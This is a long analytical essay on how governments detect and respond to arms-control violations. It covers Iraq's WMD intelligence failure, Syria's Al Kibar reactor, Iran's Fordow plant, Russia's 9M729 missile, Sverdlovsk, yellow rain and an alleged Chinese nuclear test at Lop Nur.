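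Resolution 1441 could be read either way on whether a war needed a second Council decision. It required the Council to meet and "consider the situation" if inspectors reported a further breach, but did not say that the Council had to decide anything before a war. France, Russia and China declared on the day of the vote that the resolution ruled out any automatic use of force. The American ambassador agreed that it contained no "automaticity", but said it would not stop a state from acting if the Council failed to. The ambiguity made a unanimous vote possible and postponed the dispute until the following March, when the United States, Britain and Spain abandoned an attempt to pass a second resolution. That month the British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, privately advised that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, although a reasonable case could be made without one. Ten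 days after giving that advice, he announced that the existing resolutions were sufficient.

### What the inspectors found

Iraq's declaration of 7 December contained little new evidence about the missing weapons. UN inspectors had already returned on 27 November, and they stayed until 18 March. In that time UNMOVIC, the UN body responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. The inspectors gave no notice, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly, according to a UNMOVIC report that the Acronym Institute reprinted.

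On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was more cautious. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, he acknowledged that there had been "relatively little tangible progress" by late February, but told the Council that his teams could now conduct no-notice inspections all over the country. Iraq was violating its obligations by possessing missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it had begun to destroy them.

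After the invasion, Blix reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, though the list of missing items was no shorter than before. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he also warned against assuming that Iraq still had any weapon it could not account for.

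### Mistakes by analysts

The WMD Commission blamed poor information and bad analysis. It accepted that analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, but thought their suspicion had grown so strong that they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons. In 12 years, the agencies produced no paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The Butler review found similar weaknesses in Britain, where the intelligence was too thin to support the government's conclusions.

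This explanation works best for the tubes, because analysts could have looked up the rocket's dimensions. It works less well for Saddam's decision to disarm, which he had shared with only a handful of people. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. The commission's findings support him, since even many of Saddam's generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

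### Political pressure

The commission found no case in which an analyst changed a judgement because of political pressure, but its evidence came largely from asking the analysts, who might not have noticed or admitted doing so. An Energy Department analyst did tell the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting" its nuclear programme.

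Political pressure for the 2003 war cannot have caused the earliest errors. The agencies began raising their estimate of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before Bush took office, and in 2001 the CIA adopted the theory that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. But the agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons sharply only in October 2002, when many analysts expected war and some leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face the weapons. Pressure may have contributed to that error without anyone ordering analysts to reach a particular conclusion.

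The evidence of selective presentation is stronger. The public version of the estimate, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), came out three days after the secret one. In the secret version the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public version began "Iraq has continued". The public summary also left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information. The CIA stressed that all experts agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, although the experts disagreed about whether Iraq meant to use them that way.

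The commission traced some of the missing caveats to the merging of two papers that officials had prepared separately. Even if this was an accident, the public and most of the world saw a more confident case than the agencies had made in private. Time's *no holds barred* pointed out that the commission did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without such an examination nobody could tell whether policymakers should push the agencies harder, as the commission recommended, or had already pushed them too hard. In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, concluded that the British government had presented its judgements with a certainty that was not justified. A government can overstate its certainty even when it sincerely believes that the weapons exist.

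### Iraq's own conduct

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted but did not want his enemies, especially Iran, to know how weak he was. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) how hiding weakness could deter an attack. In their model, a small state can refuse inspections so that a stronger one cannot tell whether it is armed. If an attacker would gain 1 from invading an unarmed state and lose 4 from invading an armed one, it would stay out when it thought the chance of weapons was above 20%. An unarmed state could therefore be safe as long as enough armed states also refused inspections.

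Deliberate ambiguity may therefore have made sense against Iran, but it was dangerous against the United States, which wanted to attack because it thought Iraq might be armed. If Saddam was bluffing, he was also inconsistent about it, since his government repeatedly denied having the weapons and let the inspectors back in when the threat of invasion grew.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on captured Iraqi records, puts more weight on the difficulty of admitting past violations. A state that has cheated must reveal its violations to prove that it has stopped, but each revelation also proves that it lied and may lead to more punishment. If it stays silent, the gaps in its account remain. The problem was worse in Iraq because frightened officials hid things from one another and could not always tell what Saddam wanted.

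This explains the events of the 1990s better than a deliberate bluff does. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons to hide its failure to declare them, and the documents it released in 1995 made inspectors more suspicious. Fear of Iran may still have discouraged full cooperation, and some obstruction protected Saddam from American spies. The evidence about his motives comes partly from prisoners questioned after the war, and it doesn't show clearly how much each reason mattered. These reasons also don't explain the CIA's own error in ignoring the dimensions of a rocket.

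### More time for inspections

On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that verifying Iraq's remaining disarmament tasks would take months, even with full cooperation. The IAEA had already done much of the nuclear verification. Its inspectors had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger papers were forgeries, which undermined the agencies' main evidence and the best-known public claim. The CIA still maintained that the tubes were for centrifuges when the war began.

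More time might also have narrowed some of the gaps in Iraq's account. In early 2003, inspectors dug up bombs at a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed biological weapons. A laboratory found anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them (UNMOVIC (2003)). This supported Iraq's claim that it had disposed of such weapons there, but could not show that it had disposed of them all. More digging could not have completed the account, because some records had never existed.

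Further searches could change the estimate only if analysts counted an empty site as evidence against hidden stockpiles. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had them. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them, an unsuccessful search should have lowered the analyst's confidence to about 82%. If longer inspections had raised the chance of finding them to 90%, failure should have lowered that confidence to about 47%. But in a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" showed how well hidden the mobile germ plants were. An analyst who expected Iraq to hide everything successfully would have stayed at 90% however long the inspectors searched.

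A few more months of inspections would probably have weakened the nuclear case further and lowered confidence in the rest of the case, at least among analysts willing to learn from failed searches. They would probably not have led to an estimate that Iraq had disarmed, and Bush and Blair could still have used the remaining doubt to justify going to war.

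## What happened when the suspicion was right, at Al Kibar and Fordow?

Four years after the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies correctly told President Bush that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, and Israel bombed it. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France correctly accused Iran of hiding a uranium enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. IAEA inspectors were inside the plant about a month later.

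### A building near the Euphrates

In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials described how slowly the evidence built up. By 2001 they knew of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they thought the two countries were probably working on something nuclear, but did not know what or where. Reports in 2005 pointed to the Deir al-Zor region of eastern Syria, where analysts searching satellite images found a large, unidentified building at a place they called Al Kibar.

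The building at Al Kibar was hard to identify from above. Analysts saw no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system, and Syria had disguised the building's shape with thin outer walls and a false roof.

In spring 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of ground-level photographs, some from inside the building during construction. They showed a steel liner for a reactor vessel, and vertical tubes for fuel and control rods arranged like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. American officials would not say where the photographs came from. David Makovsky reported in The New Yorker in 2012 that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had taken them from the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission.

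Somebody could have taken such photographs in a different building, so analysts compared the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images. In one case they traced a route from a crawlspace inside the building to a window with a duct coming out of it that was visible from above. Unlike in Curveball's case, the satellite images supported the source.

The analysts also considered other purposes for the site. It had no power lines to carry electricity away, no fuel storage or turbines for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes for irrigation. It did have pipes to carry water from the Euphrates and back, as a reactor would need for cooling.

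### High and low confidence

Officials gave Bush four conclusions, with different levels of confidence:

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons programme | Low |

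The last judgement puzzled reporters because the officials also said they believed it. The officials explained that their confidence level described how much direct evidence they had. They could see no other sensible use for the reactor, but they had not found a weapon design or a plant for reprocessing, the chemical step that separates plutonium from used fuel. They also could not say where the reactor's fuel would come from.

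A conclusion can be probable even when there is little direct evidence for it. Suppose the reactor's design alone made a weapons programme 95% likely, and analysts had a one in three chance of spotting a reprocessing plant if Syria had one. Failing to find one would lower the probability only to about 93%.

One official attributed the separation of evidence from assessment to "lessons learned". He did not name Iraq, but analysts had blurred that distinction in the Iraq case. The public account was still a little firmer than the private one. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) claimed "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes and did not mention low confidence, though officials disclosed it to reporters the same day.

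### Bush declines and Israel strikes

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the site. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney, who wanted an American strike, writes in *In My Time* (2011) that nobody else at a decisive meeting agreed with him, and attributes the reluctance partly to the bad intelligence on Iraq.

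Bush preferred to use diplomacy, backed by a threat of force, to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. After Iraq, he would have had to defend another attack with a judgement in which his own agencies had low confidence. The United States was also already fighting two wars, which was probably another reason for his choice.

The two governments had shared their intelligence, so they differed mainly over how much harm a mistake would do. Israel saw a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, which by the earlier formula justified acting at a lower probability. It also had little time, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. By early August 2007 the pipeline and pump house looked finished from outside, and American officials thought that Syria could start the reactor at any moment, although it would more likely need weeks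 or months of testing.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building early on 6 September 2007. The American officials said Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one.

### Seven months of silence

At first, neither Israel nor the United States explained what Israel had bombed. The American officials said later that publicity would have put Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, under great pressure to retaliate. They briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but told the public only on 24 April 2008, once they judged that the danger had receded. They also hoped disclosure would help them press North Korea for a full account of its nuclear work. The Washington Times (2008) reported that leading members of Congress criticised the administration's "veil of secrecy". Israel officially admitted the raid only in 2018.

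Syria did not retaliate, which fits the case for silence but does not prove that silence was the reason. Meanwhile, to get rid of the evidence, Syrian workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins, removed equipment, often at night, and blew up what was left on 10 October. By the end of the month they had buried the remains. The demolition briefly helped outside analysts because it exposed the reinforced concrete structures around the reactor, which matched the earlier photographs.

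### The IAEA's judgement

Nobody had told the IAEA about the reactor before the strike. In the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), Director General Yukiya Amano complained about this and about the use of force before the agency could "establish the facts".

Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and took samples that contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of processed uranium. Syria said the building had been a missile-related military facility and that the uranium came from the Israeli munitions. The inspectors thought the uranium was unlikely to have come from munitions, given the shape and distribution of the particles. Syria also said the river pumps supplied a water treatment plant about five kilometres away, but the IAEA found that Syria had connected the pumps to the plant only after the bombing.

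Some of the evidence was weaker. Other industries also used the same types of steel, and the graphite particles were too small to show whether the material was pure enough for a reactor. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. The commission said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers said it was for acid filtration. After the strike, the commission cancelled the undelivered part of the order. The agency concluded only that it could not rule out a nuclear use.

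After 2008 Syria refused further access, arguing that it owed the inspectors nothing more because the sites were military. The agency replied that Syria's safeguards agreement had no such exemption and offered to protect military secrets. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or violation was impossible, so it had to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information.

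The following month the Board found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. A secret reactor was a violation whatever its purpose, so the Board did not have to decide whether Syria wanted a bomb. But Russia and China opposed the finding, and the Council took no action on the matter.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Samples taken in 2024 at locations linked to the reactor contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government promised inspectors access. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared store. Inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" to reach the material inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

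The IAEA found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and confirmed that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy (2026), *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The Yongbyon reactor holds roughly 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria seems to have had enough to load a similar one. At Al Kibar, excavation exposed a cooling system consistent with a reactor, and the agency linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

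These findings include two of the things that American analysts lacked in 2007. A plan to extract plutonium makes a peaceful purpose harder to believe, although it is not a weapon design. The IAEA's current director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" and well suited to making material for bombs, but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

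On 9 September 2026 the Board voted unanimously to end the case (Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026)). Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, told the Board that Britain supported the decision but still wanted to know where the material had come from. Grossi said he had no current mandate to investigate North Korea's role. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, objected that this role and the full extent of the reprocessing project were still unexplained (Zappei and Colborne (2026), in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

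### The tunnels at Fordow

Iran built its secret plant in tunnels near the city of Qom, at a Revolutionary Guards base. American officials said in September 2009 that Western intelligence services had watched the site for several years. At first the services could not be sure of its purpose, because Iran dug tunnels for many reasons. They waited until construction had gone far enough to make other explanations implausible.

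On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a short letter announcing that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials believed Iran had discovered that foreign governments knew about the site. Iran denied this and said it was declaring the plant earlier than it had to. Barack Obama, Gordon Brown and Nicolas Sarkozy shared their intelligence with the IAEA on 24 September and revealed the plant publicly the next day at a summit in Pittsburgh.

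After the letter, nobody had to prove that the plant existed, but the accusers still had to argue about its purpose. Their best evidence was its size. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. With the model Iran was then using, these would have taken decades to make a year's fuel for a large power reactor, but they could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for roughly one bomb a year. Iran answered that the plant was a backup, hidden in a mountain so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed its main plant at Natanz. Israel had bombed Al Kibar only two years earlier, so fear of an attack could explain the mountain and some of the secrecy, but it does not explain why Iran kept the plant secret from the IAEA.

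### Modified Code 3.1

Whether Iran had broken the rules depended on a technical annex to its safeguards agreement. The original version of one provision, Code 3.1, required a state to give the IAEA design information about a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore legally build almost an entire enrichment plant in secret. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA's Board changed the rule. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build.

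Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003. In March 2007, after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran announced that it would go back to the original version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. Iran told the IAEA that it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build Fordow and expected the plant to operate in 2011. The letter of September 2009 was therefore early under the original rule but about two years late under the modified one.

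The IAEA held that the modified code still bound Iran because neither side could change the arrangement alone. This is the stronger reading, since a duty that a state could suspend whenever it wanted to build something would constrain it very little. But in March 2009, before the disclosure of Fordow, the agency's legal adviser had told the Board that it was hard to call following the old rule a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted that rule for many years.

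Iran's dates were doubtful too. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran said the earlier work had been for civil defence shelters. If Iran had decided to build an enrichment plant before March 2007, it had violated the modified code even by its own account of when the code applied. The Security Council had also ordered Iran in 2006 to stop all enrichment-related work, an order Iran rejected as illegal.

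The choice of rule would have made little difference in Syria. American officials thought the reactor could be weeks or months from starting, so Syria would probably have missed even the older 180-day deadline.

### Inspections and negotiations

Inspectors visited Fordow in late October 2009. The layout matched Iran's description, and no centrifuges were in place yet. In November the IAEA's Board urged Iran to stop construction, and Iran responded by announcing plans for ten more enrichment plants. Talks on sending much of Iran's enriched uranium abroad in exchange for research reactor fuel failed, and the Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010.

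By early 2012 Iran was enriching uranium at Fordow to nearly 20%, well above the level that ordinary power reactors need, and inspectors were monitoring the work. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years and to keep only 1,044 centrifuges there. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at the site in November 2019. Inspectors kept visiting until the strikes on the plant in June 2025.

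After Fordow was exposed, governments worried less that Iran would secretly make bomb material in the tunnels there and more about how fast it could do so if it expelled the inspectors.

### Why only one case led quickly to force

The strength of the evidence does not explain why the responses differed, since outsiders knew more about Fordow, which Iran had admitted, than about Al Kibar, which Syria always denied. The sites differed more in how urgent and how risky an attack was. Syria's reactor looked ready to start and stood above ground in a remote desert. Fordow was two years from operating and lay under a mountain, where Israel would have struggled to damage it. Iran could also retaliate more powerfully than Syria, and its admission gave other governments a plant to inspect and negotiate over.

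Secrecy delayed a public response in both cases. If Western governments had exposed Fordow as soon as they became suspicious, Iran could have called the tunnels a shelter, and the intelligence services might have lost their sources. Waiting gave them a stronger case, and Iran enriched no uranium there during the delay because the plant was still empty when they disclosed it. At Al Kibar, a request for inspection in spring 2007 might have given the IAEA a building to examine instead of a buried ruin. But Syria might also have refused, as North Korea did in 1993, and started the reactor while diplomats argued. An inspection would also have deprived Israel of the advantage of surprise.

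The Israeli strike achieved its immediate aim. Syria never operated the reactor, and Islamic State, which seized much of Deir al-Zor in 2014, found no working reactor there. But the strike left the fuel intact, and it stayed outside international monitoring for another 19 years, through a civil war. The fuel was natural uranium metal, which cannot be used directly in a bomb, so a thief would have needed a reactor or an enrichment plant. Because of the strike, the IAEA also had to reconstruct the case from rubble, and Assad could deny the allegation for as long as he was in power.

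At Fordow, governments avoided a war for more than 15 years and learned in detail what Iran was doing. But they left Iran with a working, heavily protected plant. Stopping enrichment there took years of sanctions and a deal that the United States withdrew from in less than three years.

### The sites that nobody found

Two successes are weak evidence of how often intelligence services find secret sites. The public record would look the same whether governments had built three such sites or twenty, as long as outsiders had found only these two.

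The known sites are also unlikely to be typical. Al Kibar and Fordow were large, took years to build and belonged to governments that Israeli and American intelligence already watched closely. Even so, satellite images alone did not identify the reactor at Al Kibar. A smaller site in a country that attracted less attention, or one whose staff kept their photographs secure, would be less likely to become known.

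In November 2009, the IAEA told its Board that Iran's declaration of Fordow had reduced its confidence that Iran was not building other secret plants. Finding one hidden site can reasonably increase suspicion, because a state that has hidden one is more likely to have hidden another.

Syria had hidden more than its reactor. In 2011 the IAEA could not determine what three other suspected locations were for, and it confirmed the fuel only in 2026, when a new government told it where to look. By then Israel and the United States had been closely monitoring one suspected storage site, known as "Site 99", for about two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). That close monitoring began some 17 years after the air strike, even though both countries already knew about Syria's nuclear work.

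## Why do governments struggle to prove a violation and to act on it?

Israel bombed Al Kibar within months of seeing the photographs, but governments have often done little about cheating even when they were confident of it. The American strategist Fred Iklé (1961), in *After Detection*, argued that catching violators was not enough to deter cheating, because a state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it expects other governments not to respond.

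*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) describes what might happen to a violator. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might react politically. The injured country might also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. If the injured country only restores that situation, the violator keeps whatever it gained in the meantime and may be no worse off than if the agreement had never existed.

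In an earlier example, a state gained 3 from an undetected violation and lost 1 from a detected one, so inspectors could deter it by detecting 75% of violations. That assumed a penalty followed every detection. If inspectors detect 90% of violations but governments respond to only half of those, the state faces a penalty 45% of the time and does better by cheating. At that detection rate, governments would have to respond to at least 83% of detected violations to deter the state. If they responded to only half, even detecting every violation would not deter it.

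A government that suspects a violation may also prefer to doubt its own evidence. Once it accepts that the other side has cheated, it may have to pay for new weapons, quarrel with allies and admit to voters that its treaty has failed. While the evidence is ambiguous, it can put all this off by asking for another report. A government that dreads having to respond can therefore be too slow to believe the worst, whereas analysts assessing Iraq were too quick to believe it because they feared missing a threat.

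### The disclosure dilemma

A government that has concluded a treaty was violated still has to convince others, and its best evidence is often secret. Publishing an intercepted phone call will lead the officials on the line to change how they communicate, but other states have to take the government's word if it withholds the recording. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods.

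Their remedy is an international organisation that can keep secrets, so that it can analyse and act on intelligence without exposing the source. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they used data on all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This fall is hard to interpret because researchers can count only the secret facilities that somebody eventually discovered. The IAEA also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, which could have reduced the number too.

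Sharing intelligence confidentially also has drawbacks. The government that supplies it can choose which violators to expose, and states that are not allowed to see it still have to trust someone else's assessment. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates, but considers it critical to effective verification.

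Governments may stay silent even when they have no intelligence source to protect. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising a violation can weaken the rules it is supposed to defend. It shows other states that cheating is more common than they thought, and it makes the violator look more threatening. A neighbour that had been complying might then start its own weapons programme.

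### Russia's 9M729 missile

The United States spent more than four years trying to persuade others that Russia had broken the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, but it did not name the missile or publish its evidence. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to check on site.

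Russia complained that it had received no proof. American officials replied that they had privately given Russia more than enough detail to identify the missile. When they publicly named it as the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged having the missile but said its range was within the limit.

The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the evidence more fully in November 2018. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal on its own. But if both tests used the same missile, Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile able to fly a banned distance. Outsiders could not check this without the American tracking data.

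In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Viewing a closed canister could not have revealed the range. Russia also accused the United States of violations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington denied this. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, though the Pentagon said the Romanian site lacked the equipment to fire one.

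NATO's position hardened gradually. In December 2017 the allies said that the missile raised "serious concerns", and the following July they called a violation the "most plausible assessment". On 4 December 2018 their foreign ministers concluded that Russia had violated the treaty. The Dutch government had recently told parliament that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. But President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, and the allies had good reason to avoid a public split, so their statement was partly a judgement of the evidence and partly a show of unity.

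The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Leaving freed the United States to build similar missiles, but it did not make Russia give up the 9M729. In February 2026, more than 11 years after the original finding, the United States was still restoring the balance, in Iklé's terms. *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (DiNanno, 2026) described American missiles of the formerly banned ranges as "near deployment" that month.

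### Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

During the Cold War, the United States made two accusations about biological and toxin weapons that looked much alike at the time. Both relied on incomplete evidence, and the Soviet Union denied both. American officials were right about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about "yellow rain" in South-East Asia.

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military microbiology laboratory. When American officials raised the matter the following March, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because livestock in the region do catch anthrax naturally. Soviet doctors presented this explanation to American scientists in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible.

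In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, said that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city the next month. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the authorities showed that victims had breathed in the spores. In 1994, Meselson and his colleagues reported in *Science* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before people fell ill, a pattern that bad meat would be very unlikely to produce.

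Even then, the leak alone did not prove that the laboratory was making weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective research, and the team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. Better evidence of a weapons programme had come from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments raised his claims with Moscow privately while also negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over Germany and nuclear weapons.

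U.S. Secretary of State Alexander Haig made the yellow rain accusation in September 1981, announcing that the Soviet Union's allies had used fungal poisons in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. An American laboratory had found fungal toxins on vegetation from Cambodia. But scientists who examined the yellow spots on leaves and stones that refugees had brought out found mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the poison on purpose.

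Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, proposed that the yellow spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which sometimes leave their nests in large numbers to defecate. The pollen grains in the samples were hollow, as if bees had already digested them. In 1984 a shower of bee droppings fell on the two scientists during fieldwork in Thailand. British government chemists also tested samples and found none of the toxins. Bee droppings can't account for everything the refugees said they suffered, and some researchers still think that chemical attacks of some kind took place. The US government never withdrew its accusation.

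When Haig made his accusation, nobody had established how often yellow spots appeared in forests where no attack had happened. Without that figure, nobody could judge from the spots how likely an attack was. At Sverdlovsk, investigators could test both explanations of the anthrax outbreak against a map of the deaths, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia let them in. Moscow denied the true charge as firmly as the doubtful one, so its denials did not help outsiders tell them apart. Outsiders could not just rely on the best-known expert either, because Meselson had a strong case that the yellow spots were bee droppings but had been wrong to find the tainted-meat explanation of Sverdlovsk plausible.

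### A tremor near Lop Nur

In the same speech in February 2026, DiNanno quoted Iklé's view that what counts is the "political and military consequences" of a violation. He then accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, saying it had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. According to DiNanno, China hid its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

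*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the accusation as the first direct U.S. claim that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. Its 2020 report noted extensive digging and the use of explosive containment chambers at Lop Nur, China's test site, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The report also described China blocking the test-ban organisation's access to data from seismic stations, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

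The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors. On the day of the speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, about 450 miles away, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

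Floyd (2026) issued a second statement that day, saying that the network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements were consistent, because a network can record a tremor without finding any sign that it was a nuclear test. But anyone who heard only the first could have thought that it cleared China.

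NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and tends to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. The signal had this pattern, but NORSAR cautioned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. It also could not determine the precise location, which had settled the Kara Sea case in 1997. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, though positions calculated from such faint signals can be quite inaccurate.

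Even if the tremor was an explosion, seismic waves cannot show whether it was nuclear, because a mine blast would produce similar ones. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the CTBTO network's data for 21 to 23 June, searching for weak signals that resembled past events. In a large region around Lop Nur, his method produced 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the standard bulletin listed only one. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. Kitov identified none of them as a nuclear test, and analysts had not yet checked the computer-generated list.

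Decoupling makes the question harder. The strongest effect on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. At that factor, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 4 tons. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies that put the factor in hard rock at 20 to 40, which would make the same explosion look like 8 to 15 tons. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities, or 30 to 60 tons. Experts disagree on which figures apply. Liang notes that China's past tests were in granite and other rock, while Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the area's salt deposits would suit decoupling.

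The accusation is difficult to disprove, because a faint signal is consistent with both a well-hidden test and no test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or in the tunnels without leaving a visible sign. The US government may have other intelligence that would settle the matter, but it would then face the disclosure dilemma.

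China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had said the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that promise just before he accused China. This is a reason to examine the American claim carefully, but it is not evidence of what caused the tremor. Yeaw later repeated the charge in Geneva, where his delegation also met Chinese officials, according to WTOP.

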